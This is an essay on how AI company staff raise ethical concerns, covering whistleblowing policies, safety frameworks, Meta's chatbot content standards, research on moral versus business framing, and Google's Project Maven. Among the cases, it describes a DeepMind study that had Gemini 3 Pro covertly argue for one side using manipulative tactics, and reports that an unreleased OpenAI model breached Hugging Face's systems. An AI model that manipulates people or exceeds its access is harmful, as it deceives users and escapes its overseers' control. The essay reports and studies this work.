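Employees can't word their concerns to fit a reporting policy they haven't read. AIWI's *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* (2025) reports that many of the current and former frontier lab staff AIWI interviewed didn't know, understand or trust their companies' reporting systems. One felt poorly informed about the procedures and said it was "uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed, and people who talk to a whistleblower charity may be more worried than their colleagues.

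In 2026 AIWI invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey that may provide better numbers. The survey covers which concerns they could raise, what stops them from speaking up and how companies evaluate reported concerns. AIWI has promised to publish a report. Because respondents don't have to name their employer, AIWI plans to screen out impostors with questions that only insiders should be able to answer.

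Some of the distrust concerns who reads the reports. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* noted that OpenAI's earlier channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a complaint led to a lawsuit. OpenAI has since put its Compliance team in charge, though AIWI says it is still unclear how independent that team is from lawyers and executives.

AIWI also warns staff about the danger of reporting internally. It cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, in which 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported inside their company. But about 75% of the regulator's successful whistleblowers had also started internally, so the share would likely be high even if internal reporting carried no extra risk. The gap may reflect a real danger, or only that the figures describe different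 groups of people.

Raising a concern outside the company has its own risks. OpenAI (2026) reminded staff when it announced its new policy that confidentiality agreements still prohibit them from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. The policy protects reports to government agencies and Congress, but it lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct. Independent safety evaluators, who test models for the companies, aren't government authorities, so the protection for reports to government doesn't cover reports to them.

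In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, reports both sides. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and one said the company had told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Koch leads AIWI and is not a neutral observer, and outsiders can't tell from the public statements who is right. Whether the researchers' conversations counted as part of their jobs or as misconduct under OpenAI's policy depends on whether the company had authorized them to share what they did, not on whether they were talking about a safety concern.

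## How safety frameworks and content standards decide which harms count

An employee has less persuading to do if the company has already promised in writing to look for the harm that worries her. AI companies make such promises in safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test models for and how they will respond to any they find. They also write content standards for which chatbot answers staff and contractors should accept. Before a launch, somebody has to check for the dangers a framework lists, but an employee worried about a harm that no document lists has to find a colleague willing to spend time on it.

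### How a listed danger becomes work

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, in which a model speeds up AI research. For each one, staff write a threat model describing how the capability could lead to severe harm, and set two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches "High" if it could give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological threat. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

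Before a launch, staff test the model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. If the model has crossed the High threshold, staff must also report on its safeguards, and OpenAI promises not to release it until they reduce the risk enough. At the Critical threshold, the company promises to halt development until it has worked out which safeguards would be enough. The advisory group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate decides, without the group if necessary, and the board can reverse the decision.

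These rules can interrupt expensive work. In August 2026 OpenAI said that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that another unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Employees worried about cyberattacks could cite a threshold that OpenAI had published, but it had published none for loneliness among users.

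OpenAI said at the same time that it was rewriting the framework, so its criteria may change. OpenAI also needs people to apply the criteria. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria, which it drew partly from Meta's safety framework. One criterion is that the harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

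OpenAI tracked persuasion as a category until April 2025, when it introduced these criteria and dropped persuasion. The table below applies the criteria to it. The last column is one possible reading, since OpenAI didn't publish a judgment on each criterion.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Does persuasion meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the capability to severe harm | Probably, for example through propaganda that sets off mass violence |
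| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Partly, because researchers can measure changed opinions more easily than what those opinions lead to |
| Severe | A realistic way to cause harm on the scale defined above | Only in extreme cases, since a rigged election need not kill anyone |
| Net new | An outcome nobody could achieve with 2021 tools at that scale or cost | Debatable, because propaganda is old but cheap personal conversations with millions of people are new |
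| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or that nobody can feasibly put right | Often not, because opinions tend to shift gradually and other people can argue back |

OpenAI said the framework was for risks that met its definition of severe harm, that persuasion didn't fit the criteria, and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, by banning the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and by investigating misuse.

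Difficulty of measurement can't be the whole reason OpenAI left out persuasion. The company created a second list, called Research Categories, for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet all five criteria. It put nuclear weapons on that list, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information, but it didn't put persuasion on either list.

OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025), so a high enough rating for persuasion could have delayed a launch while it was a tracked category. Fortune reports that the new framework divided safety experts, some of whom praised its clearer categories.

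There is a good argument for a short list. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and a panel that had to review every possible harm would have less time for biological weapons. But measuring harm in deaths and dollars is still a choice, and it leaves out most of what is wrong with deceiving voters, for much the same reason that an expected-loss estimate leaves out consent.

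### How Google DeepMind made manipulation measurable

Five months later, Google DeepMind moved in the other direction. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. This is the company's term for a level of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protections. A model reaches the manipulation level if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result.

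The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also covers cyberattacks, the dangers of misaligned models and automated AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It gives no numerical threshold for "severe" and still labels the manipulation level "exploratory".

The company's researchers had to distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion before they could test for it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines rational persuasion as influence through facts and reasons that a person can examine, and manipulation as influence that bypasses the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

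They then distinguish "process harm" from "outcome harm". An attempt to manipulate someone always causes process harm, because it fails to respect the person's ability to decide for themselves. It causes outcome harm only if it works and leaves the person worse off. Process harm is close to what Diberardino and colleagues would call a wrong, since it can occur even if the victim loses nothing.

The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. Participants rated their belief about a question in public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the question for at least five exchanges with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of arguing for one side. In one group of conversations, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the goal but no tactics and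 told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read information cards, which also favoured one side. Everyone then rated their belief again and decided whether to act on it, including with money.

Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative tactics in the model's messages as a proxy for process harm, and measured changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. The model changed what some participants believed and did, but using more tactics didn't consistently make it more successful, so a company can't assume that measuring one harm also measures the other. Results also varied by country and subject. King (2026) reports in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the model was least effective at manipulating people about health.

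Both proxies have limits. The researchers couldn't ethically cause participants serious harm, so they looked for small effects that might indicate larger ones. Their measure of outcomes also can't distinguish people the model manipulated from people it persuaded with good arguments.

The researchers measured more than the framework covers. Its critical level depends on expected harm at a severe scale. A model that constantly tried to manipulate people and nearly always failed might therefore never reach that level, even though it would do a great deal of process harm. The framework also treats manipulation as misuse, in which a "threat actor" exploits the model, so it is a poor fit for a companion chatbot whose own developer trained it to keep lonely people talking.

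Still, Google DeepMind listed the danger before there was a settled test for it, while calling research on the subject "nascent". In Axios's *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a representative said the company had developed a new set of evaluations. Google DeepMind published the full methods six months later. OpenAI's criteria, by contrast, require a usable measure before a capability can become a tracked category. A provisional category gives staff a reason to keep improving the measure, but it can remain provisional for years.

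### How the law brought manipulation back at OpenAI

In May 2026 OpenAI listed manipulation again, in a separate document called the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The document explains how the company meets legal requirements, including California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When OpenAI (2026) announced the document, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

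OpenAI has done less work on manipulation, the newly listed risk, than on the others. For the other risks, it describes three tiers of increasing capability and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It has no tiers for manipulation and says it is in the early stages of working out how to assess it. It argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand. That is reasonable for influence operations, because investigators can only find a network of fake accounts once it exists. But without tiers, no test result on manipulation would automatically require OpenAI to hold a model back.

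The two documents also set different severity thresholds. The legal one uses a threshold close to SB 53's (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage), far below the Preparedness Framework's. OpenAI acknowledges that the definitions may differ. If an employee thinks a model could cause 500 deaths, the legal document would cover her worry but the Preparedness Framework probably wouldn't.

### The four worries under the frameworks

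Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, like the other two companies' frameworks, is about catastrophic dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research.

All three companies' frameworks cover the worry about a mass-casualty weapon, but none is well suited to the worry about lonely users. Under OpenAI's criteria, the harm to those users is too gradual, and the company could in principle retrain the chatbot once somebody noticed. Capability tests also miss training on people's work without consent, because that isn't a dangerous capability of the finished model. They miss the sale of a model for surveillance because the objection is to the customer's purpose, which capability tests don't measure.

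Even a worry that fits a framework can lose some of its moral content. OpenAI says it may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It would have to admit the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind considers whether other public models are equally capable and less protected, in which case its own release probably adds little risk. This reasoning makes sense as a way to minimize deaths, but like the expected-loss formula, it leaves out whether the company would be complicit in them.

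### Whether other rules cover the rest

One could reply that safety frameworks are for catastrophes, and that companies handle other harms through usage policies, which tell customers what they may do, and through rules on how models should behave. In their frameworks, OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many harms below its severity threshold, and Google DeepMind says its framework complements other responsibility and safety practices.

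For lonely users, the reply is partly true. When OpenAI dropped persuasion, it said it would keep studying its models' effects on emotional wellbeing. In October 2025 it announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused ‘Head of Preparedness’* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned models' potential impact on mental health when he advertised for the role that December. The job listing itself was about capabilities that create risks of severe harm. Evidently, a chief executive can raise a worry that doesn't meet the criteria in the company's framework.

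A usage policy may limit surveillance better than a capability test, because it can forbid a purpose. But the company interprets its own policy, and can rewrite it or agree to different terms with a valuable customer.

This reply does not work when an employee objects to training on data without consent. Usage policies govern customers and behaviour rules govern a model's answers, but the company did the training before there were any customers or answers to govern. Whether to train without consent is mainly up to copyright lawyers and the discretion of managers.

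The other rules also tend to have less power over a launch. OpenAI promises to withhold a model that crosses the High threshold for biology until it has adequate safeguards. When it moved persuasion to other policies, it named prohibited uses and promised investigations, but set no level of persuasive power at which it would withhold a model. An employee can report a customer who breaks the ban on political campaigning, but she would have a harder time arguing that a model is too manipulative to release, because she has no written limit to cite.

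### Meta's list of acceptable answers

A company can also write detailed rules on an everyday harm and get them badly wrong. Meta's safety framework covers catastrophic risks, but a separate internal document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", covered what its chatbots could say to children. Reuters obtained the document and reported on it in August 2025. It was more than 200 pages long and set out which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots.

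The standards allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and to comment on a child's attractiveness, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also let chatbots demean people on the basis of race, and make false claims as long as they added that the claims were untrue. According to the document, acceptable answers weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

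Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, according to Reuters, and so had its chief ethicist. Outsiders don't know what the approvers said to each other, so they can't tell whether someone objected and was overruled, objected without using ethical terms, or didn't see a problem.

Companies need lists like this because contractors rating thousands of answers without written examples would each apply their own standard. But with a list, contractors can rate an answer by comparing it with the examples on either side of a line, which here separated romantic talk from explicitly sexual talk. That comparison leaves out whether a chatbot should romance a child at all, which the standards already allowed. A contractor who thought a romantic answer to a child was plainly wrong would have had to reject something the rules required her to accept.

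Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the examples after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that they were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged that the company had enforced its policies inconsistently. The standards permitted some ways of describing a child and forbade others, which suggests that somebody had thought about where to draw the line, though errors are easy to make in a document of that length and the approvers may not have read every example.

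The day after the report, Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation. Later that month, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies warning them not to harm children. Meta then said it would train its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss self-harm or suicide with them. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version.

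Meta's critics read the examples and called them wrong without having to estimate a probability or quantify the harm first. Meta didn't try to defend the examples.

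## Whether the wording changes what managers do

When no written rule covers a worry, an employee has to persuade somebody, and many people assume an economic argument will work best. Mayer gave the example of Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, who in 2015 cancelled the company's events in Indiana in protest against a state religious freedom law. Benioff said he had "deliberately sought to make a business case", not a moral one, because he was a CEO and not a pastor or politician.

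Researchers have run few controlled experiments with AI practitioners, so the evidence on whether that assumption is right comes instead from charities, factories and climate policy.

### Moral and economic arguments compared

The most direct test is *The money or the morals?* (Mayer, Ashford and colleagues, 2019), which combined three field surveys with an experiment. Employees counted as successful if they got their managers to give a social issue time, money, attention or other resources.

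Michigan Ross' *Fostering Social Change at Work Takes More Than Money* describes a survey of 141 working adults, almost half of whom recalled raising an important social issue with management. The issues included local charities, race and gender at work, and disaster relief, according to Rice Business' *Cause And Effect*. People reported the most success when they had used moral language and presented the issue as fitting the organization's mission and values.

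In that survey the same person described both the argument and its result, and people may remember their successes as more principled than they were. Another survey avoided this problem by questioning 88 pairs of employees and managers. The employees reported whether they had appealed to values, made a business case or fitted their argument to the company's mission. Their managers rated how persuasive the employees had been and reported whether the organization had then taken up the issue. Moral language tied to the mission was again more effective than economic language or moral language alone.

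Mayer's explanation is that a moral argument with no link to the company's values can backfire by reminding the manager that the issue has little to do with the company's main business. Rice Business gives the example of a campaign for clean drinking water, which is easier to sell to managers at a water utility than at a paper mill. For the employee worried about lonely users, "this is wrong" would then be a weaker argument than "we say our technology benefits humanity, and it is cutting lonely people off from their friends."

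The experiment complicates this advice. Mayer and colleagues asked 170 adults to imagine being supervisors at a manufacturing company where an employee had suggested a green technology. Participants read business and moral arguments for it, and rated the employee as more persuasive when the argument was about business. Mayer suggested that they may have answered based on how they thought managers should decide, with profit always in mind.

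Mayer and colleagues nevertheless count the experiment as support for their hypothesis, which was mainly about moral arguments tied to the company's values. This is compatible with the good result for economic language if the moral argument did poorly on its own and improved when it was tied to those values. But this was the only one of the four studies in which the researchers controlled the wording, so the result for economic language can't be dismissed.

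The surveys, by contrast, cover real workplaces but can't show that the wording caused the success. Employees with a sympathetic boss may use more moral language, as Sonenshein's students did when they wrote to a sympathetic company, and also get what they want more often, even if the boss would have agreed to any wording. The same doubt applies to tying a request to the organization's mission, since a water utility, for example, has reasons to care about clean water however the request is worded.

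The requests also differ from those an employee at an AI company is likely to make. A company that agrees to support disaster relief spends some money and keeps selling its products. The employee worried about lonely users wants her company to change a product that people use heavily, which might cause her manager to miss a target. Mayer and colleagues' results are encouraging evidence that a manager will listen to a moral argument, but much weaker evidence that he will give up revenue because of one.

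### Why guilt might matter

Moral language could move a manager in at least two ways. He might feel inspired to help other people, or he might expect to feel guilty if he did nothing. Mayer and colleagues tested both explanations and found support only for guilt.

If they are right, a moral argument works best on a manager who knows about the harm and thinks it is his responsibility. That is a problem in the kind of company Jackall described, where bosses prefer not to know the details, and in any company where several teams share a decision. A product manager may not feel guilty about lonely users if the safety team and the lawyers have both approved the feature, and each of those teams may think the choice was his.

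An employee could make her request more specific by naming the decision her manager can make and what will probably happen to users if he doesn't make it. The studies didn't test this approach. It is also risky for her, because people may resent whoever made them feel guilty, and AI staff already worry about colleagues labelling them troublemakers.

### When a business argument may do better

Environmental advocates were seeking support for their concerns inside companies long before AI ethics teams existed. In *Individual Environmental Initiative*, Andersson and Bateman (2000) used surveys and interviews with 132 environmental champions in American businesses to find out what distinguished their successful attempts. Successful champions did more to look out for environmental issues, framed and presented them in particular ways, and used several tactics to influence people. Whether some of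 these behaviours succeeded depended on how strong the company's environmental outlook already was.

This dependence on the company may be one reason studies of framing disagree. In a company with strong environmental commitments, a champion can appeal to beliefs her managers have already expressed. Elsewhere she may be able to appeal only to cost and customers. Participants in Mayer and colleagues' experiment had to imagine a manufacturer, which many people would expect to care about costs first.

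The effect of the wording also depends on the issue. Environmental projects often save energy or materials, so a business case for them can be true. Supporting disaster relief usually saves less money. AI companies have both kinds of issue. An employee who wants to fix an unreliable model can honestly say that customers will pay for a better one. Someone who wants the company to ask authors for permission may have to admit that this will cost more.

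*The Business Case for Sustainability* (Schifeling, 2024) reviews the role of business-case arguments in companies' environmental work. It concludes that a business case is neither necessary nor sufficient for sustainable innovation. Having one sometimes helps innovation, but can hinder it when people become fixated on the business case.

Managers in the same company may also respond differently to the same wording. Mayer's talk covered three further studies of whether a company's stated reasons for valuing diversity affected managers' hiring decisions. The business case worked better with white men, and the moral case worked better with women and members of racial minorities. An employee's knowledge of her own manager may therefore be a better guide than any average result.

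### How moral arguments become economic pressure

A moral argument can change a company's plans even if it doesn't persuade the chief executive, because it may persuade other people whose cooperation the company needs. Schröder (2012), in *How moral arguments influence economic decisions and organizational legitimacy*, studied this at five German engineering companies that wanted to move production to lower-wage countries. At each company he interviewed a member of the management board, a trade union representative and the head of the works council, which represents employees. He gave the companies and their managers false names.

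| Company | Who controlled it | Whom the moral arguments targeted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhle | The founding family | Managers | Staff accepted wage cuts and production stayed |
| Tehnwolder | Family managers, with an industrial investor as majority owner | Managers | Production stayed |
| Wolder | A financial investor | Staff and the public | The company cut jobs, but fewer than planned |
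| Steche | A financial investor | Staff | The investor replaced the chief executive, and staff later agreed to the move |
| Fernlich | Stock market shareholders | Staff and the public | The company moved less production, and later |

Wolder and Tehnwolder make a useful comparison because they had once been a single company and had similar products, costs and profits. Consultants advised Wolder's chief executive, an outsider installed by the investor, to cut up to 2,700 of 4,500 German jobs. The works council demanded a second opinion, and another consultancy found that the company could save as much by cutting 800. The works council also argued that the chief executive had a responsibility to the workers and that the public would turn against the company. He eventually cut somewhat more than 800 jobs.

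Tehnwolder's managers had close ties to the region, and the works council reminded them of the obligations they had said they felt towards it. The managers cut no jobs, and afterwards maintained that staying was more profitable. Schröder concludes that moral arguments had changed what they considered economically rational. This was possible because nobody could reliably calculate what a move to China would cost. No chief executive at the five companies gave up a plan he was sure was profitable just because someone called it immoral.

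The public promises of Tehnwolder's owner later limited what he could do. He had advertised his company as the responsible alternative to Wolder. Two years later, when his managers wanted a 40-hour week in return for keeping production at home, the works council quoted his promises back to him. The chief financial officer said he left the negotiations "with empty hands". Staff at an AI company that advertises itself as the responsible one can use its public statements in the same way.

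Fernlich's chief executive was harder to embarrass. He planned to close a profitable plant to raise the company's profit rate by half a percentage point, and said he had no special duty to German workers. The union took the argument to the newspapers. A quarter of customers near the plant reportedly began a boycott, a bank downgraded the shares, and, according to the union, almost the entire German staff stopped work. Management put the cost of the dispute at €15 million, about two and a half years of the savings it had expected from the move. An anonymous expert put it at €50 million, or more than eight years of savings.

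By the time Fernlich changed its plans, its managers could justify the change on financial grounds alone, but the costs they weighed existed because other people had made a moral judgment. Practitioners who ask colleagues what would happen if ProPublica found out are trying to get the same effect without a scandal.

Even an unfair accusation can create this kind of pressure. The union circulated pictures of a tearful young father, although the company had exempted most workers with families from the layoffs. The press barely discussed the chief executive's point that a foreign worker has as much claim to a job as a German one.

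A moral complaint does not always change the decision that people objected to. Steche's staff had accepted wage cuts in return for a promise to keep production in Germany, and then a worker found a note on a copying machine about plans to move it anyway. Work became careless, customers complained about quality, and the investor appointed a new chief executive. The staff's moral complaint had been mainly about deception. He dealt with that and won their trust, and they agreed to much the same move. An AI company could likewise satisfy many critics by consulting them properly, and then launch its product as planned.

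Schröder's cases can't show how often moral pressure works, because he chose companies where the metalworkers' union said it had worked. German employees also have works councils and strong unions, which few AI researchers have. But a company that competes for a small number of researchers has reason to keep their goodwill, so their disapproval may hurt the company even if they have no union.

### How a weak penalty can backfire

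An employee who doubts that her manager will respond to a moral argument may point to a possible fine instead. This is somewhat risky, because people can treat a small penalty as a price.

*Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999) reports three studies of dilemmas in which each person gains by not cooperating, but everyone is worse off if nobody cooperates. AI companies would face such a dilemma if they had all promised to run an expensive safety test, since each could save money by skipping it. In two of the studies, people cooperated less under a weak system of monitoring and sanctions than under none. The second study suggested that this was because sanctions led people to see the choice as a business decision instead of an ethical one.

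In a talk reported in City Ethics' *Institutional Corruption Conference IV*, Ann Tenbrunsel said that people who think they are making a business decision weigh costs and benefits, while people who think they are making an ethical decision consider fairness, harm and the greater good. *It's Just Business* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann, 2022) later found in experiments that people's outlook affected whether they misrepresented things. Changing how much people thought about costs and benefits or about others could strengthen or weaken this effect.

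Suppose that skipping a safety test would save a company $20 million, with a 10% chance of being caught and fined $1 million. The expected fine is $100,000. A manager who thought of the test as a promise might have run it without comparing the fine with the savings. If his employee opens with the fine, she encourages him to make that comparison, which favours skipping the test.

The $1 million in this example is the maximum civil penalty under California's SB 53, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. The line in Meta's internal document about accepting fines is what one would expect from people who have come to see penalties as a cost of business. An employee who cites the law could reduce the danger of managers seeing it that way by mentioning the company's promise as well as the possible fine.

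Tenbrunsel and Messick's result is about weak sanctions, so it gives no reason to avoid mentioning a serious one, such as the $1.5 billion Anthropic paid over pirated books. Companies also have compliance departments whose job is to follow the law whatever the size of the fine, and an experiment on individual choices can't measure their effect.

### What happens after the manager agrees

Mayer and colleagues measured whether an issue won support, which leaves open how long the support lasted. Christopher Wright and Daniel Nyberg followed five large companies in Australia from 2005 to 2015, in banking, manufacturing, insurance, media and energy. All five had publicly promoted their work on climate change. In LSE Business Review's *We can't rely on corporations to save us from climate change* (2018), Wright and Nyberg describe how that work declined in three stages:

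- In the framing stage, senior executives presented climate change as a business issue. They talked about innovation, opportunity and outcomes in which everybody wins, and avoided talk of sacrifice or regulation.
- In the localizing stage, managers turned this into projects such as energy savings and "green" products. They also devised measures to prove that the projects paid, including sales figures and employee satisfaction.
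- In the normalizing stage, after criticism from shareholders, other managers, politicians and the press, the companies wound the projects back or folded them into vaguer programmes on "sustainability" and "resilience".

A senior manager at an insurance company called climate work "a nice thing to have in good times". Once executives had justified it as a way to make money, they had little defence for it when profits fell or a new chief executive wanted to get "back to basics".

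An AI company could go through the same stages with lonely users. Executives might announce that healthy relationships with chatbots are good for business, and a team might add break reminders and track whether users who see them keep their subscriptions. If too many of those users cancelled, the company could drop the reminders without anyone deciding that the users' loneliness no longer mattered.

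But Wright and Nyberg had no comparison group of companies that made a purely moral case for climate action. Such companies might have started fewer projects and abandoned them just as quickly. Australia also rolled back climate measures during the decade, including its Clean Energy legislation, which removed some of the business reasons for acting. The five histories make it plausible that a business case weakens a commitment over time, but they don't show how much of the decline was due to the way executives had justified the commitment.

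### How business reasons sound to the people concerned

A business case can also put off the people it is supposed to benefit. Oriane Georgeac and Aneeta Rattan examined the reasons companies give for valuing diversity. About 80% of Fortune 500 companies gave business reasons and fewer than 5% cited fairness, according to Carrier Management (2022). The rest gave no reason or made no public statement.

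Georgeac and Rattan then ran five experiments, reported in *The business case for diversity backfires* (2022). In one, 151 LGBTQ+ professionals read an organization's statement justifying diversity on grounds of either performance or fairness. Those who read the performance version expected to feel less belonging there and, as a result, were less attracted to the organization. The researchers found a similar effect among African American students and among women, but not men, looking for jobs in science and engineering.

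The wording may also affect how people perform. Georgeac and Rattan told Time about a practice interview for consulting jobs in which interviewers rated women lower if the women had first read a business case rather than a fairness case. The interviewers didn't know which case anyone had read. Men's ratings didn't differ between the two cases.

Georgeac's explanation is that people infer from the wording whether a commitment is absolute or depends on "how the firm is doing" (Time/Charter, *How organizations can improve worker buy-in on diversity efforts*, 2023). The Australian insurance manager's remark suggests that they are right to wonder which it is. People who already work for a company may be less wary. Catalyst's *How to Talk About Diversity With Employees to Achieve Your Company's Objectives* reports that both kinds of reason improved employees' experience of inclusion, although fairness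 had about twice the effect.

The participants in the experiments seem to have worried that an employer would judge them as members of a group. Safety researchers have no obvious equivalent of that worry, so the experiments don't show that an AI company puts them off by saying that safety is good for business. More generally, an argument made to a manager can reach other audiences. If an employee wins a safeguard by citing revenue, the company may then give the same reason in public, where users can judge for themselves how long the safeguard will last.

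### Whether AI companies' missions help

If Mayer and colleagues are right that moral language works when it fits a company's own values, it should work unusually well at AI companies whose stated mission is to benefit humanity. An employee worried about lonely people can point out that the mission already covers them, whereas at a paper mill she might have to show that they are relevant to the company's purpose. She can also hold executives to their public statements, as Tehnwolder's works council did.

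A mission this broad can support either side. A manager who believes that a new model will speed up medical research may think he has a moral duty to release it soon. He could take the employee's objection seriously and still reject it without guilt, because he thinks delay would hurt more people. At a company that openly cared only about profit, he would have no moral argument to answer her with.

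Appealing to the company's mission also supports some worries better than others. No manager could argue that a mass-casualty weapon benefits humanity, but one could argue that training on books without consent does, because it produces a better model, even if the writers object. An employee who thinks the company wronged those writers may weaken her case by appealing to the good of everyone. On surveillance, she and her manager might both appeal to public safety but disagree about whom the public needs protection from.

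A company's stated mission may also differ from the values its managers act on. In the mission-driven companies Crane studied, it differed from the values managers were willing to discuss with staff. The company's preferred words matter too. OpenAI's public articles mention safety far more often than ethics, so an employee there might do better to say that the company is failing in its duty to keep users safe, which is still a moral claim, than to say that it is behaving unethically.

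Outside the workplace, the evidence that moral appeals change behaviour is mixed and the conditions for success are poorly understood, according to the meta-analysis *The Behavioral Impact of Moral Appeals* (2026). Predictions about AI companies, including favourable ones, should therefore be cautious.

To test the prediction directly, researchers could give managers at several AI companies one of four memos about lonely users. The memos would present the same facts but cite revenue, the law, a moral duty, or a moral duty tied to the company's mission. The researchers could then ask each manager to move engineers from an upcoming launch to the problem. If managers who read the mission memo moved no more engineers than the other managers did, Mayer and colleagues' finding would not hold in this setting, at least for requests that require a sacrifice. If managers rated that memo the most persuasive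 but still moved no engineers, that would also count against the finding.

Real decisions could also provide evidence. If AI companies regularly acted on moral objections from staff before any court, regulator or journalist took an interest, that would support the idea that managers respond to guilt. Schröder's account of Fernlich would describe them better if they acted only once an outsider had made inaction harmful to the company.

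## Decisions in which the wording can be followed to an outcome

Four disputes over AI have left enough letters, leaked messages and official explanations for outsiders to compare what objectors said with what happened next. Google staff protested against a military contract, OpenAI's testers had doubts about a chatbot update, Microsoft staff campaigned against sales to the Israeli military, and Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for two purposes. In all four, it is easier to establish what the objectors said than the reasons for the decision, because newspapers, customers, rival companies or courts also played a part.

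### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed a contract that let the Defense Department use its AI to analyse drone footage for Project Maven. The deal was part of cloud chief Diane Greene's push to sell to the government, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

That month Fei-Fei Li, the cloud business's chief scientist for AI, discussed with its head of defence sales how to publicize the work. "Avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI," she wrote, in an email quoted by Business Insider. She called weaponized AI "red meat to the media".

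After the email leaked in 2018, Li told the New York Times that it was against her principles to work on any project she thought would weaponize AI. If she already worried in 2017 that Maven would do that, the quoted lines are a clear case of moral muteness, because in them she treats a question about weapons as a question about the press. But she was replying to colleagues who wanted publicity advice, and she may not have thought of Maven as a weapon.

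Other staff raised the moral question inside the company. Greene assured them that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. In April 2018 some 3,000 employees replied with an open letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* prints the letter in full. The employees began by saying they believed that "Google should not be in the business of war". They wrote that Google could not hand its "moral responsibility" to third parties, and that helping the military with surveillance that might lead to deaths was "not acceptable".

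They also made a business case, warning that Maven would "irreparably damage Google's brand" and its ability to hire. In Sonenshein's terms, they embellished the issue. They asked Pichai to cancel the project immediately and to adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

Later that month Greene told staff that the company was drafting ethical principles and that she was sorry it had signed the contract without any, Fortune (2018) reported. More than a dozen employees resigned over the project, according to an article co-written by Peter Asaro, a New School professor who helped write a letter of support from academics. On 1 June Greene announced at a meeting that Google would not renew the contract. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) says that, according to people who spoke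 to Gizmodo about the meeting, she explained that the backlash had been terrible for the company.

Greene's reason matches the business half of the letter, but the moral half probably mattered too. The backlash existed because thousands of people thought the work was wrong, much as in Schröder's account of Fernlich, and a letter about brand value alone would probably have attracted fewer signatures. Greene might also have agreed with the staff's moral argument and still given a commercial reason, since executives can be morally mute too.

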